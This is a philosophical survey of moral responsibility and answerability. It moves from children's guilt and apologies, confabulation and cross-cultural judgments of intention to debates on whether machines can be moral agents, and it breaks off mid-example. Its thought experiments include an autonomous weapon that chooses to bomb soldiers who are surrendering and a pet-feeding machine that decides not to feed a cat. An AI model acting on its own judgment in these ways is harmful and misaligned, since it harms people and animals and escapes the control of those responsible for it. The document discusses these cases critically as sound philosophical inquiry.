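Michael Tomasello, a psychologist influenced by Darwall, thinks people first come to owe one another things as partners in a shared activity. In an experiment he ran with Maria Gräfenhain and colleagues (2009), an adult either agreed with a child to play a game together or just joined in. Someone then tempted the child away with a more exciting game. Three- and four-year-olds who had agreed to play were more likely than the others to look at the adult or hand over the toy before they left. They seemed to think they could not just walk off.

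Amrisha Vaish, Malinda Carpenter and Tomasello (2016) tried to distinguish guilt from sympathy. They arranged mishaps for 62 two-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds, and varied whether the child had caused the mishap and whether it harmed anybody. The two-year-olds tried to repair the damage whenever someone suffered from it, whoever had caused it. The three-year-olds did most to repair it when they had caused the harm themselves. The younger children simply wanted the victim to be well, while the older ones had begun to treat the harm as something they had done.

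*Evolutionary foundations of social identity* interprets this guilt as a sign that children have adopted their group's view of them and are not just protecting their reputations. It also cites an experiment in which five-year-olds showed more guilt, and were more willing to make amends, when a member of their own group did something wrong than when an outsider did. But a child who expects a scolding may also hurry to repair the damage, and it is hard to tell from her behaviour which motive she has.

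Such feelings are difficult to measure. Researchers interpreted children's posture as shame after the children had failed to help someone, but acknowledged in *Young children show negative emotions after failing to help others* that their measure might not distinguish shame from sadness or frustration. Other researchers look at what children do next. *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function* describes toddlers who thought they had broken an experimenter's favourite toy. Those who confessed or tried to mend it were later quicker to help her with something else. Guilt might explain this, but children who were already more helpful might also have been more likely to confess or try to mend the toy.

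Children learn early what other people's guilt means. Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello (2011) showed children films of people who had damaged something. Five-year-olds expected the victim to be angrier with someone who showed no remorse, and they gave more to a remorseful wrongdoer when sharing things out. Four-year-olds drew such conclusions only if the person said sorry.

An apology may not be enough if the act looks deliberate. Waddington, Proft and colleagues (2023), in *Five‐year‐old children value reasons in apologies for belief‐based accidents*, told 96 children in north-west England about two girls who each tore up a boy's drawing and apologised. In one version, both girls smiled and tore the paper on purpose, and one of them explained that she had thought the picture was hers. In the other, both gasped as they tore it, and one explained that she had been trying to see it better. Austin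 would say that the smiling girl tore it by mistake and the gasping girl by accident. The children then chose which girl to help, play with and trust with a toy.

The five-year-olds preferred the girl who gave a reason, but only in the version with the mistake, where the boy could not have known why she did it. One of their complaints about the other girl was "She said sorry, but she didn't say why." The four-year-olds had no preference. The five-year-olds' result was fairly fragile. Their preference was only just statistically significant, and when the researchers compared the two versions directly, they found a difference only in whom the children would trust. A second experiment, with 48 five-year-olds, gave clearer results. The children much preferred a girl who had thought the picture was hers to one who said she had thought the boy's picture wasn't good. So they were judging the reason,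 not just rewarding whoever said more.

Children also fit their reasons to what a partner already accepts. Maria Mammen, Bahar Köymen and Tomasello (2018) asked pairs of three- and five-year-olds to decide together which characters to punish. If a character had put a yellow toy in the wrong box, the children cited the rule about boxes. If he had stolen something, they usually said only that he had stolen it. Presumably they thought their partner didn't need to be told why stealing was wrong.

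These experiments show that children have some stake in others' feelings, and some grasp of when people owe a reason, before they start school. This is consistent with the developmental claim. But the claim is that children *need* these things to become moral agents, and testing that properly would require raising children whom nobody ever reproached. Most of the children studied also came from Western families. Even among them, researchers disagree about timing, and *Inter-group trade-off between intentions and outcomes in children's forgiveness* notes conflicting findings on whether five-year-olds consider intention when they forgive.

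Early brain injuries provide rare evidence of what happens when an emotional capacity is missing from the start. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two adults whose frontal lobes were damaged before they were sixteen months old. Both grew up in stable homes, but they lied and stole without remorse, and when they discussed moral dilemmas they thought mainly about avoiding punishment, as young children do. People who suffer similar damage as adults may also behave badly, but they can usually still explain why the behavior is wrong. This suggests that people need some emotional responses to learn moral reasoning, but not to remember what they have learned, which fits the developmental claim better than the constitutive one. But the study described only two patients, and the damage also affected their ability to plan and to learn from consequences, so a lack of concern for other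 people may not be what impaired their moral development.

### People who don't know their own reasons

By the age of five, children expect a wrongdoer to say why she did it. But psychologists have found that adults often cannot accurately say why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair furthest to the right, and 12 per cent chose the pair furthest to the left. The shoppers said they had chosen by quality. Nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

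This is confabulation, which means sincerely giving a reason that was not the real cause. But the shoppers may have been partly right. If being last made a pair feel softer, a shopper who said she chose it because it felt softest was right about her reason and only unaware of why it felt that way.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) made the error easier to identify. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. In three of the fifteen rounds, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87 per cent of the switches at the time. Some explained their choice by citing a feature that only the face they had not chosen had. The researchers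 call this choice blindness, and *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that others have since found it in several kinds of choice.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested how well people know their own minds about morality, a more serious matter than which stranger's face they prefer. In a park, 160 people each rated twelve moral statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). Half rated general principles and the rest rated current controversies, such as whether it was right to hide immigrants whom the government had ordered to leave. The statements on the first page were on a slip of paper that came off when the participant turned the page, exposing versions of the same statements, some with the opposite meaning. The experimenters then asked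 participants to read out three of their answers and explain them. Two of the three statements had been reversed, so the participant's ratings now expressed the opposite of what they had meant.

The participants noticed slightly less than half of the changes. Over two thirds of the participants accepted at least one reversed answer, and 53 per cent argued for the opposite of their original view so clearly that three independent raters all agreed they had done so. Those who thought they had strong moral opinions noticed no more changes than the rest. People noticed more often when their ratings were extreme, but they still missed nearly a third of the changes to answers at the endpoints of the scale.

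Hall and colleagues suggest that some participants were being flexible about hard questions. They do not conclude that people have no real moral opinions. They also see a problem for theories in which moral judgments come from gut feelings and reasons come afterwards, because an opinion that went against a gut feeling should have felt wrong. The participants may have found arguments for the printed answer and been convinced by them.

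People can do better with help. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces, but after some choices an interviewer guided the participants in recalling exactly how they had chosen. After this guidance, they noticed 80 per cent of the switches. Ruth, however, is unlikely to have a trained interviewer with her when she goes to see Daniel.

### What a demand for reasons can require

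The experiments concern snap choices and answers on a questionnaire, but Vallor and Vierkant report that some philosophers think such findings should make us reconsider whether humans are responsible agents at all. A burglar who plans a break-in knows why he bought a crowbar, because he had to keep the plan in mind to carry it out. People are probably least reliable when explaining why they liked, noticed or forgot something, and Daniel has to explain why he forgot.

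Confabulation matters most when the false reason hides something the victim could complain about. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) asked people to choose between a man and a woman for the job of police chief, where one candidate was streetwise and the other was well educated. Participants tended to think the job called for whichever quality the man had. Those who chose him could have given the rejected woman a reasonable-sounding explanation and believed it.

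In another experiment, participants had to say which qualities mattered before they learned which candidate was the man, and the bias disappeared. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reached a similar conclusion in a review of research on accountability. People who know in advance that they will have to explain a decision to someone whose views they don't know tend to think about it more carefully and self-critically, while people who learn this only after deciding tend to defend what they have already done. This supports part of the practical claim, since being answerable can improve conduct, but it also suggests that much of the benefit comes before anyone asks for an explanation.

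We can still ask people for their reasons afterwards, as long as we don't treat the answer as an eyewitness account of the decision. Suppose Daniel says he forgot the cat because his brother visited unexpectedly, when really he had been putting off going out in the rain. Ruth can check part of his story with the brother. She can also hold Daniel to it. If he claims that only an unexpected visitor could make him forget, and then forgets again on a weekend when nobody visits, she can use his own explanation against him.

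Confabulation counts against a strict version of the condition, which requires moral agents to be able to report the true causes of their acts. Hardly any human would meet that version. A more realistic condition is that moral agents can consider a challenge to their reasons and correct themselves when the evidence is against them. The participants in the park had no chance to show this, because nobody challenged the views they were defending.

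### Accounts and apologies in everyday life

Sociologists have studied the social effects of explanations rather than their accuracy. In *Accounts* (1968), Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman adopted Austin's distinction between excuses and justifications and listed the forms of each. People excuse their actions by saying that it was an accident, that they didn't know, that they couldn't control their urges, or that someone else got them to do it. They justify their actions by saying that nobody got hurt, that the victim deserved it, that they owed it to a friend, or that their critics do worse.

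Scott and Lyman emphasised that an explanation has to suit the person who hears it. A man who misses work may satisfy his friends by saying he had a hangover, but he would be unwise to tell his boss the same thing. On their view, people learn which explanations their group accepts. So a person could become very good at giving acceptable explanations without caring whether they are true.

Erving Goffman, in *Relations in Public* (1971), wrote that someone who apologises splits himself into a guilty part and a part that sides with the offended person and accepts the rule. Adam Smith described conscience in almost the same way, but Goffman was describing something people do in front of others. When a man bumps into a stranger on the street, he says sorry, she says it's all right, and they both walk on. He need not feel remorse, but he has to show that he doesn't think he is entitled to bump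 into people.

Goffman relied on his own observations and on examples from books and newspapers, mostly American, and Scott and Lyman also worked from examples. They had no samples or controls, so they could show how accounts work but not how common they are. Their examples support a practical claim about answering, since people need some way to get along again after an offence, but they give little support to a claim about feeling, because the exchange often works without feeling.

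According to Weiss, in *Ethics, Value, and Interaction*, the anthropologist Webb Keane opens *Ethical Life* (2015) with the dilemma of whether our sense of ethics is innate or comes from outside, for instance from divine law or an existing culture. Keane looks for an answer in how people deal with one another. Everywhere, people take turns in conversation, notice what others are attending to, and ask one another what they are up to. Harkness (2016), in *A bottleneck in the plenum*, summarises Keane's argument as the claim that this interaction "affords" ethical life.

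Metapsychology's review of *Ethical Life* explains this term with the example of a chair. A chair is suited to sitting, but you can also stand on it or pile books on it. Similarly, having to explain yourself gives you an opportunity to think about whether you acted well, which you may or may not take. In a text published by the Critical Realism Network (2016), Keane describes the person I owe an account to as someone through whose eyes I see myself and who can trade places with me. He adds that giving accounts prompts ethical reflection but is not itself about ethics.

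Keane did his own fieldwork on the Indonesian island of Sumba, where followers of the ancestral Marapu religion were losing ground to Protestants. Pulp's *The Whole Range of Human Possibilities*, an interview about Keane's later book *Animals, Robots, Gods*, quotes his description of the two groups' quarrel over animal sacrifice. Christians accused the Marapu people of wasting animals. The Marapu people replied that they killed only as a ritual duty and always with a prayer, whereas Christians killed out of greed whenever they wanted meat. Each side had to justify its own killing, and the Marapu people did so by turning a habit they might otherwise never have defended into a principle.

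This example shows how a challenge can produce moral reflection. Keane shows that being questioned often leads people to think about right and wrong, but this doesn't support the constitutive claim, because someone could still do that thinking alone.

### Whether everyone asks why

If demands for explanation were part of moral agency, we would expect to find them in every society. Anthropologists have reported that people in parts of the Pacific say it is impossible to know what goes on in another person's mind. Duranti (2014), in *Opacity of other minds*, traces the name "the doctrine of the opacity of other minds" to Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey. They thought that people who hold the doctrine are less willing to guess aloud what others want, not that they are unable to guess.

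*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) describes Rumsey's study of conversations and legal disputes among the Ku Waru people of highland Papua New Guinea. In disputes, people almost never said what someone else was thinking, and they argued that only God could know why a person had committed an offence. But Ku Waru parents and children talked about lying much more than North American families did. Rumsey concluded that the doctrine that others' minds can't be known expresses suspicion of what people claim about their motives. The Ku Waru would not be surprised by choice blindness, in which people sincerely give reasons for choices they did not make, though they seem to worry more about lies than about honest mistakes.

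Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues ran the largest experiment on the subject, reported in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016). They told short stories to 322 people in ten societies. The participants included hunter-gatherers, herders, small farmers, and residents of Los Angeles and a rural community in Ukraine. In the stories, a man hit someone, took a bag, poisoned a well or ate a forbidden food, either deliberately or by accident. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether the man should be punished and what others would think of him.

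Overall, people judged deliberate acts much more harshly than accidental ones. Intention mattered most in judgments of theft and hardly at all in those about forbidden food. Its effect was largest in Los Angeles and Ukraine. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa, where people judged even accidental poisoning about as severely as deliberate poisoning.

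The researchers also varied why one man hit another. Almost everywhere, people were much more lenient if he had a justification, either that he was defending himself or that he had to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. In Los Angeles, people also made large allowances for a man who wrongly thought he was breaking up a fight, which is an excuse, and for one with a history of mental illness, which Strawson would treat as a possible exemption. On Yasawa, neither made any difference. If these results are right, justifications may be closer to universal than excuses or exemptions.

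Dan Sperber doubts that they are right. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (Cognition and Culture), he points out that the Yasawans gave nearly the same mild answer to every story about intention, and may have pointed to the middle of the scale just to be polite. The theft in the story also took place among strangers, whereas nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else, and villagers there consider stealing from an expensive resort less serious than stealing from a neighbour. Clark Barrett replied that the comparison was still worth making, but conceded that differences in how people understood the stories might explain some or even all of the variation.

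Sperber's criticism is a good reason not to rank whole societies by how much they care about intentions, and Barrett himself later argued against doing so. Barrett and Saxe think that people everywhere consider intentions in some situations and ignore them in others. In Madagascar, for example, Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that people expected incest to bring disaster on the community even if the couple did not know they were related. But the same people thought that someone who broke a neighbour's bucket by accident should apologise and replace it, while breaking it on purpose could lead to a village assembly and a fine. Americans also ignore intentions when they judge someone for speeding.

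None of these experiments directly tested whether people demand explanations. Participants judged characters in stories rather than confronting a wrongdoer and hearing his reply. The research does show that people can hold someone answerable without asking about motives. They may want to know what happened, who will pay for it and whether it will happen again. This fits Duff's broad idea of an answer, which Vallor and Vierkant adopt, better than Shoemaker's, which is about the agent's judgments.

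A society can hold people answerable for something they did not do. Barrett and Saxe cite a survey of historical ethnographies that found some form of collective guilt in 45 of the 71 societies with enough information to tell. If a man kills someone, his relatives might have to pay for it even if they knew nothing about the killing. They are answerable to the victim's family, but nobody need think that they did wrong.

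Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, village courts try to restore peace between people who must keep living together. After an accident or a first offence, they arrange compensation without asking about intentions, and the offender's family and neighbours usually help to pay. They send serious and repeated offenders to the formal courts, which call witnesses and examine what the accused intended.

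## Can a machine that cannot be hurt be a moral agent?

Unlike an offender in an Enga village court, a machine has no relatives to help it pay and no neighbours it must go on living with. Suppose Ruth gives up on Daniel and buys a machine that watches her cat, learns its habits and decides when to feed it. One weekend the machine decides not to feed the cat at all. Many philosophers would say the machine has done nothing wrong, because it is not the kind of thing that can do wrong.

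One argument for this has two premises:

1. A being can be a moral agent only if it has feelings or can suffer harm.
2. Current machines have no feelings and cannot suffer harm.

If both premises are true, current machines are not moral agents. Most of the dispute is about the first. On the second, Véliz (2021) admits in *Moral zombies* that she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, but adds that she cannot prove it of rocks either. Researchers have since begun to look for emotion-like states in large language models, the programs behind current chatbots, so the comparison with rocks seems less apt than it did. But a state can resemble an emotion in some ways without anyone feeling it.

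### A weapon that nobody can punish

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. The weapon has not malfunctioned, and may have worked out, for example, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow asked who would be responsible for this war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong people, and the officer who sent it did not choose the target.

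The only remaining candidate for responsibility is the weapon itself. But Sparrow thought that holding someone responsible means treating them as a fit target for punishment, and that punishment has to make its target suffer. The army could scrap or reprogram the weapon, but neither would be a punishment if the weapon didn't suffer from it. Since he also thought that someone must be responsible for deaths in war, he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

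Sparrow's argument is weakest in its step from responsibility to the capacity to suffer. An English court can hold a defendant responsible by convicting her and then discharge her without penalty. Sparrow could reply that she is still the kind of being a penalty could hurt, but he would then have to explain why that matters more than whether she understood what she was doing.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders avoided the problem in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) by separating moral agency from responsibility. They counted something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its own state unprompted, and can change the rules by which it does so. Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Ruth's machine would pass this test. Floridi and Sanders would call it "accountable" for the cat's hunger, meaning that it caused the hunger,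 but not "responsible", which requires the right intentions. People could still correct, isolate or delete it.

Véliz objects that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as open to praise and blame. She also points out that a tornado operates without human help. The comparison is a little unfair, since a tornado does not learn, but she is right about the main point. Ruth would want to find the source of the trouble and fix it, just as she wanted to with the jammed feeder. Floridi and Sanders have identified a class of machines that need watching, but they have not shown that these machines can do wrong in the sense that Daniel can.

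### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one, but has no experiences. A zombie Daniel would forget the cat, blush when Ruth complained, apologise and pay the vet, all without feeling anything.

Véliz argues that the zombie would not be a moral agent. Moral agents act for moral reasons, and she thinks that something can be a reason for someone only if it matters to them, and that nothing matters to a being that cannot feel. If Ruth told the zombie that he was standing on her foot and hurting her, he would step back, but Véliz doubts that he would be responding to the reason Ruth gave, because he would have no idea what pain is like.

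Algorithms are further from moral agency than the zombie, since they do not behave like us in most respects. Véliz gives the example of programs that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by targeting people in poor areas who have clicked on ads for payday loans. The programs do not consider whether this is right, and they cannot quit. She also wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it reasons. This part of her case is out of date, because a user can now often change a chatbot's answer by giving it a reason, and chatbots refuse some tasks. Véliz could reply that the reason doesn't matter to the chatbot, but that reply depends entirely on her claim about feeling, and no longer on what machines fail to do.

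Her former doctoral student Jen Semler rejects that claim in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025). Semler imagines a team trying to build a robot moral agent that can have any ability except consciousness, the felt side of experience. The robot could still store information and use it in reasoning. Semler argues that it could have four abilities that moral agency requires.

A machine that cannot be hurt could act intentionally, because beliefs, desires and intentions need not involve feelings. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker to write on a whiteboard, without feeling anything in particular.

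A robot that cannot be hurt could still have moral concepts. Raffaele Rodogno argues that nobody can fully grasp what "morally wrong" means without moral emotions. He compares someone who lacks them to a blind person who has a device that identifies colours, but who cannot grasp how particular colours are connected with moods. Semler replies that the blind person still has the concept of red, and can learn that blue makes people feel calm. Similarly, the robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, and that causing pain is bad, without knowing what pain feels like.

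A machine that cannot be hurt could respond to moral reasons. Semler describes a man who can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander, or a slower one that would injure nobody. To respond to moral reasons, he has to notice the risk of injury, count it against the quick route, and be able to choose differently if the facts were different. A robot could do all of this without feeling torn.

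Finally, it could understand why an act was wrong. Semler borrows a test from the philosopher Alison Hills, who says someone with this understanding can, for instance, follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case.

Véliz claims that we need some experience of pleasure and pain as a starting point for understanding pain, but not that we must have felt every kind. Semler answers that such experience explains less than it seems to. Having been sad does not enable someone to understand depression, and we can see why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though we cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

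The octopus example is not decisive. We may know that suffering is bad for an octopus because we know that suffering is bad for anything that suffers, and we may have learned that by suffering ourselves. Semler acknowledges that nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that something could have it is partly speculative.

But Semler is right to ask what the zombie would fail to understand, and why this would stop him from being a moral agent. The zombie could explain to Ruth why he should have fed the cat. Perhaps he resembles Levy's tourist, who is still responsible for being rude although he does not appreciate how degrading his gesture is. If the comparison holds, the zombie's lack of feeling would make him less blameworthy, but he would still be a moral agent.

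Véliz also argues, following Hume, that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act, so a being without feelings would have no motive to do what it believed was right. Semler replies that a desire can move a being to act without any feeling, and that a being with no pleasures to pursue might even have fewer selfish desires than we do. They disagree about what a desire is. A machine could have desires if a desire is any state that combines with beliefs to produce action, but not if a desire must involve a felt pull, as Véliz thinks. The broader definition sets a rather low bar for having desires, but the narrower one seems to exclude many ordinary human desires, such as wanting a marker.

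Semler still accepts that current machines are not moral agents. The doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) argues that existing systems lack beliefs and desires, and show very little of the competence with moral reasons that moral agency requires. This verdict may need revising as machines improve, because on one theory the thesis considers, a being has beliefs if the best way to explain its behaviour is to suppose that it does, and machines' behaviour can change quickly.

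### Appearing to care

In 2010, Mark Coeckelbergh compared robots without emotions to psychopaths. He thought a robot that only followed rules would lack the emotions needed for full moral agency and would be dangerous.

Comparing machines to psychopaths is useful but limited. A con man with psychopathy has feelings about himself, and breaks rules because he wants money or enjoys deceiving people. A robot that wanted nothing would have no such motive. It would be more likely to go wrong by following its rules in a case they did not fit. Véliz imagines a programmer who tells a machine never to make people cry, as a rough substitute for not making them suffer. The machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but other unforeseen cases would turn up.

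Coeckelbergh suggested that future robots might learn to *appear* to have emotions, and that this might be enough to make them "quasi-moral". Human morality also relies on appearances, because we never observe other people's feelings directly. We judge whether someone is ashamed, for example, by whether they look ashamed.

But Ruth takes his expression as a sign of what he feels. If she found out that he had practised it in the mirror and felt nothing, she would reasonably think he had deceived her. With a machine, she would know from the start that a company had designed the expression to satisfy her. Coeckelbergh shows that she often has to act on appearances, but not that appearances are all she cares about.

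Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, makes a bolder argument from the same starting point. Gogoshin accepts Strawson's link between responsibility and practices such as blame and praise, but thinks these practices respond mainly to behaviour, because we cannot see one another's reasons. A man who helps a stranger to impress onlookers will usually get the same thanks as one who helps out of kindness.

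Gogoshin argues that blame also influences behaviour. Suppose a man promised to help a friend move house but stayed in a sports bar to see the end of a match, and his friend resents it. The resentment makes breaking promises unpleasant for him, which gives him another reason to keep them. It doesn't tell him why breaking this one was wrong, because unless he has an excuse, he already knew he should keep it. In this way people train one another to follow moral rules. Gogoshin concludes that an agent is responsible if it can reliably behave as those rules require, so a robot that could do this would be responsible too.

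We can judge people only by what they do, but we may be judging more than their actions. A doctor can learn about a patient's lungs from his cough, but she treats the lungs. If the helpful man admits that he was only showing off, the stranger may feel less grateful, though the help was the same.

Oddly, the theory would also excuse the most persistent wrongdoers, including those who could behave well but see no advantage in it. Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral rules, even though others treat them as responsible, lack the capacity that would make them responsible.

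Gogoshin concedes that a robot could not feel guilty, and that people who blamed one might get no satisfaction from it and overlook the humans behind it. But the same is true of some people, such as those whose addiction or illness prevents them from making amends. Gogoshin proposes that institutions should help the victims in both cases. That help would not make the robot a wrongdoer, because institutions also help people harmed by things that cannot be responsible, such as floods.

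In a later article, *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (2024), Gogoshin assumes that artificial agents cannot deserve blame simply for what they did, and questions whether the idea that anyone deserves such blame is worth protecting. On this view, the people and interests behind a machine matter more than whether it can stand in for a guilty human.

### Companies and guilt

Companies are a useful test of the first premise because many philosophers regard them as moral agents, although a company has no feelings of its own. In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017), Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess considered the objection that moral agents must be capable of guilt. They argued that a company can have a state that functions like guilt in the ways that matter to moral agency, even if the company doesn't feel it.

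For example, a firm that has poisoned a river might conclude through its own procedures that it did wrong. It might therefore apologise, pay the people who fished there and store its chemicals differently, even though this reduced its profits. If guilt matters because of what it leads wrongdoers to recognise and do, the firm seems to have what matters about guilt.

Christian List extends the comparison to machines. According to Gogoshin, List thinks a responsible agent must be able to judge its choices morally and act on those judgments, get the information it needs, and control what it does. A company can meet the first condition with an ethics committee or a compliance department, and List sees no reason in principle why a machine could not meet all three.

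Unlike machines, companies consist of people. When the firm apologises for the river, some of its directors may have lost sleep over it. Semler notes that someone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness could say that a company borrows it from its members.

To test this reply, we can imagine the firm gradually replaces all its staff with machines but still investigates its mistakes and compensates its victims exactly as before. Björnsson and Hess's argument suggests that it would still be a moral agent. Anyone who disagrees has to say what the employees' feelings added. Perhaps a guilty employee would have noticed wrongs that the procedures missed. That would be a good reason to keep her, but it would only show that feeling helps a moral agent, not that a moral agent needs it.

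To have an equivalent of guilt, Ruth's machine would have to recognise that it had let the cat go hungry and that this was wrong, and the recognition would have to change what it did later, even if that made its other goals harder to achieve. These conditions don't require feeling, but a machine that only played a recorded "I'm sorry" would not meet them.

### The responsibility gap

If the machine is not responsible for the hungry cat, perhaps its makers are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) points out that traditional accounts of responsibility usually describe people whose actions have direct, well-defined consequences. Technology complicates this because it affects what people decide and how.

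Andreas Matthias named the resulting problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. A mechanical loom also works without constant supervision, but its makers know what it will do. If it injures someone, the blame usually falls on whoever should have foreseen or prevented the injury. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could have predicted, even when it works as designed. Matthias thought it would be unfair to blame them for harm they could not have foreseen or prevented. Since the machine was not a moral agent, nobody would be responsible, which he thought would offend people's sense of justice.

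The obvious reply is that someone chose to use an unpredictable machine. If Ruth knew that her machine might do something strange, she could have asked a neighbour instead. This reply is strong when the alternative is safe, but weaker when the machine does better than people overall, because refusing to use it would also cause harm. For example, a hospital that gave up an unpredictable but very accurate system might miss more cancers.

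Vallor and Vierkant discuss several ways to fill the gap. A court could fine the manufacturer, but they doubt a fine would satisfy people if a driverless car drove through a homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam. Sven Nyholm treats the people and the machine as acting together, but each person's share may be so small that punishing any of them seems unjust. Holding society as a whole responsible would leave the victims with nobody in particular to complain to. Daniel Tigard, who denies that there is a special gap for machines, points out that we already deal with dogs that bite, and that we can demand better of machines in future without thinking they deserve to suffer.

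Semler's thesis suggests another way a gap might arise. It distinguishes beings whose acts can be wrong from beings that can be responsible for what they do. If a machine belonged only to the first group, it could do something wrong that was nobody's fault.

### The clinician and the automated diagnosis

Vallor and Vierkant think Matthias misidentified the problem. If responsibility disappeared whenever people lacked knowledge and control, it would often disappear from ordinary life too. They cite an experiment in which a national flag, shown too briefly to notice consciously, shifted people's votes towards centrist parties. Researchers dispute how reliable such findings are, but the argument does not depend on them, since Daniel did not know why he forgot the cat and Ruth still expected him to answer for it.

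Vallor and Vierkant compare two wrong diagnoses to show what they think is special about machines. In one, a clinician misdiagnoses a patient, and he is left permanently disabled. She honestly cannot say why she misread his symptoms. Both of them still know that she is the one who must answer for it, even if she was not to blame. She may lose her reputation or her job, and his distress may make her more careful, or more willing to check her guesses with a colleague.

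In the other case, the patient uploads his test results and an automated system makes the same mistake. A medical professional checks samples of the system's diagnoses from time to time, but neither she nor the software engineers and data scientists she works with have ever met him. He does not know which of them should answer for his disability, and they may not know either.

Vallor and Vierkant then imagine the same case, except that a single doctor invented and built the system and is the only person who uses it. She may understand no better than the team did why it made the mistake, but she clearly must answer to the patient. The team's ignorance therefore cannot be why the patient had no one to answer him. The inventor does have more control than any one member of the team, because she can withdraw or rebuild the system, so the example separates responsibility from knowledge more clearly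 than from control.

They say the automated case has a "vulnerability gap". The patient is exposed to the system, but nobody behind it has accepted his trust and is exposed to his response. The machine cannot fill this role because it has no moral emotions. The people who could are often too far away and too numerous, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

This problem is older than AI, and people already meet it when they complain to large companies. Vallor and Vierkant argue that automation makes it worse by dividing up acts that one person used to perform. Someone who would be ashamed to copy another artist's work may feel no shame when an image generator does it for her.

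Their airline example shows that giving people a human to complain to is not enough. A stranded passenger can shout at the agent behind the desk, who may well be upset. But an automated system cancelled the flight and chose the new one, and she can only read him what is on her screen. He has no fair complaint against her, and hurting her feelings will not improve the airline. She is wronged too, because her job prevents her from helping someone who needs it.

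Mandi Astola suggests that groups should develop something like virtues, so that they are less likely to do harm. Vallor and Vierkant reply that many separate organisations usually build and run an automated system, so there may be no single group to improve. Even if an airline were virtuous, its desk agent might still be able to offer only regret.

They also reject Gogoshin's view that reliable good behaviour is enough for moral agency. Like McGeer and Vargas, they think blame should improve the agent as well as the behaviour. When engineers adjust a machine until it behaves well, the moral understanding behind the improvement belongs to the engineers. Per-Erik Milam similarly argues that an asteroid does not become a responsible agent just because someone can steer it away from the Earth.

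This is a good reply to Gogoshin, but it depends on the machine's lack of understanding rather than its invulnerability. If Semler's robot existed, it would understand why people complained and could correct itself, so the comparison with an asteroid would fail.

### Whether the clinician has to be vulnerable

Vallor and Vierkant's minimum requirements for moral agency include abilities such as moral awareness, understanding and judgment, but not vulnerability. This counts against reading them as defenders of the constitutive claim, even though they say that current machines are not moral agents and think that the reactive attitudes are part of what responsibility is.

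Their main example does not support the constitutive claim either, because the clinician differs from the evaluation team in two ways. The patient trusted her in particular, and his reaction can hurt her. Either difference could explain why she owes him an answer. Suppose she is rich, fully insured, about to retire and indifferent to what patients think of her. She would still owe him an answer, because he trusted her with his diagnosis. The passenger can hurt the airline agent, but the agent does not have to answer for the cancelled flight. People seem to owe answers because of what they did and what others trusted them to do.

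A defender might reply that the patient is at least entitled to blame her, as with the tyrant whom nobody can punish. But that would not show that a machine must be able to suffer before anyone can hold it to account.

The practical claim is more convincing. A clinician who knows that she will have to face her patients has a reason to be careful that a distant evaluator may lack, and the patient has somebody to talk to. But more exposure is not always better, because people who fear punishment tend to hide their errors. Aviation authorities therefore offer pilots some protection from penalties if they report their own mistakes. Vallor and Vierkant allow for this by requiring that reactions be appropriate and not exaggerated. They do not claim to have a full solution, but their example of the inventor suggests looking for someone who has accepted responsibility for the system's patients and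 has enough power over the system to act on their complaints. The airline agent has not accepted that responsibility and does not have that power.

They also think that facing one another's complaints is valuable apart from its effects on behaviour, because it helps people understand themselves and trust and care for one another. This gives them a reason to worry about replacing clinicians with machines, even if the machines made fewer mistakes and could be moral agents without having feelings. Semler reaches a similar position, arguing that a machine can be a moral agent without being conscious but cannot fill some roles in the moral community. Hearing what a wrong diagnosis has done to someone's life may be one of those roles.

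## Can a machine answer for what it does?

Ruth could also complain to the machine itself. Suppose it has a built-in chatbot, and she asks why her cat went hungry all weekend. The chatbot replies within a second, faster than Daniel did and with a better explanation. She reads that the camera mistook a shadow for food, that the machine should have weighed the bowl as well, that it is very sorry, and that it will weigh the bowl in future.

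The reply contains an excuse, an apology and a promise. Some writers deny that any of this is an answer, because they think there is no one there to mean it. Others think a machine can give a real answer even if it could never deserve blame.

### A life behind the words

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, relies on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita rather than on his own earlier argument about punishment. Sparrow imagines a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, the father will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they don't, his organs could save three people. Adam enters the details into an app that predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise. He does what it recommends and sleeps well that night.

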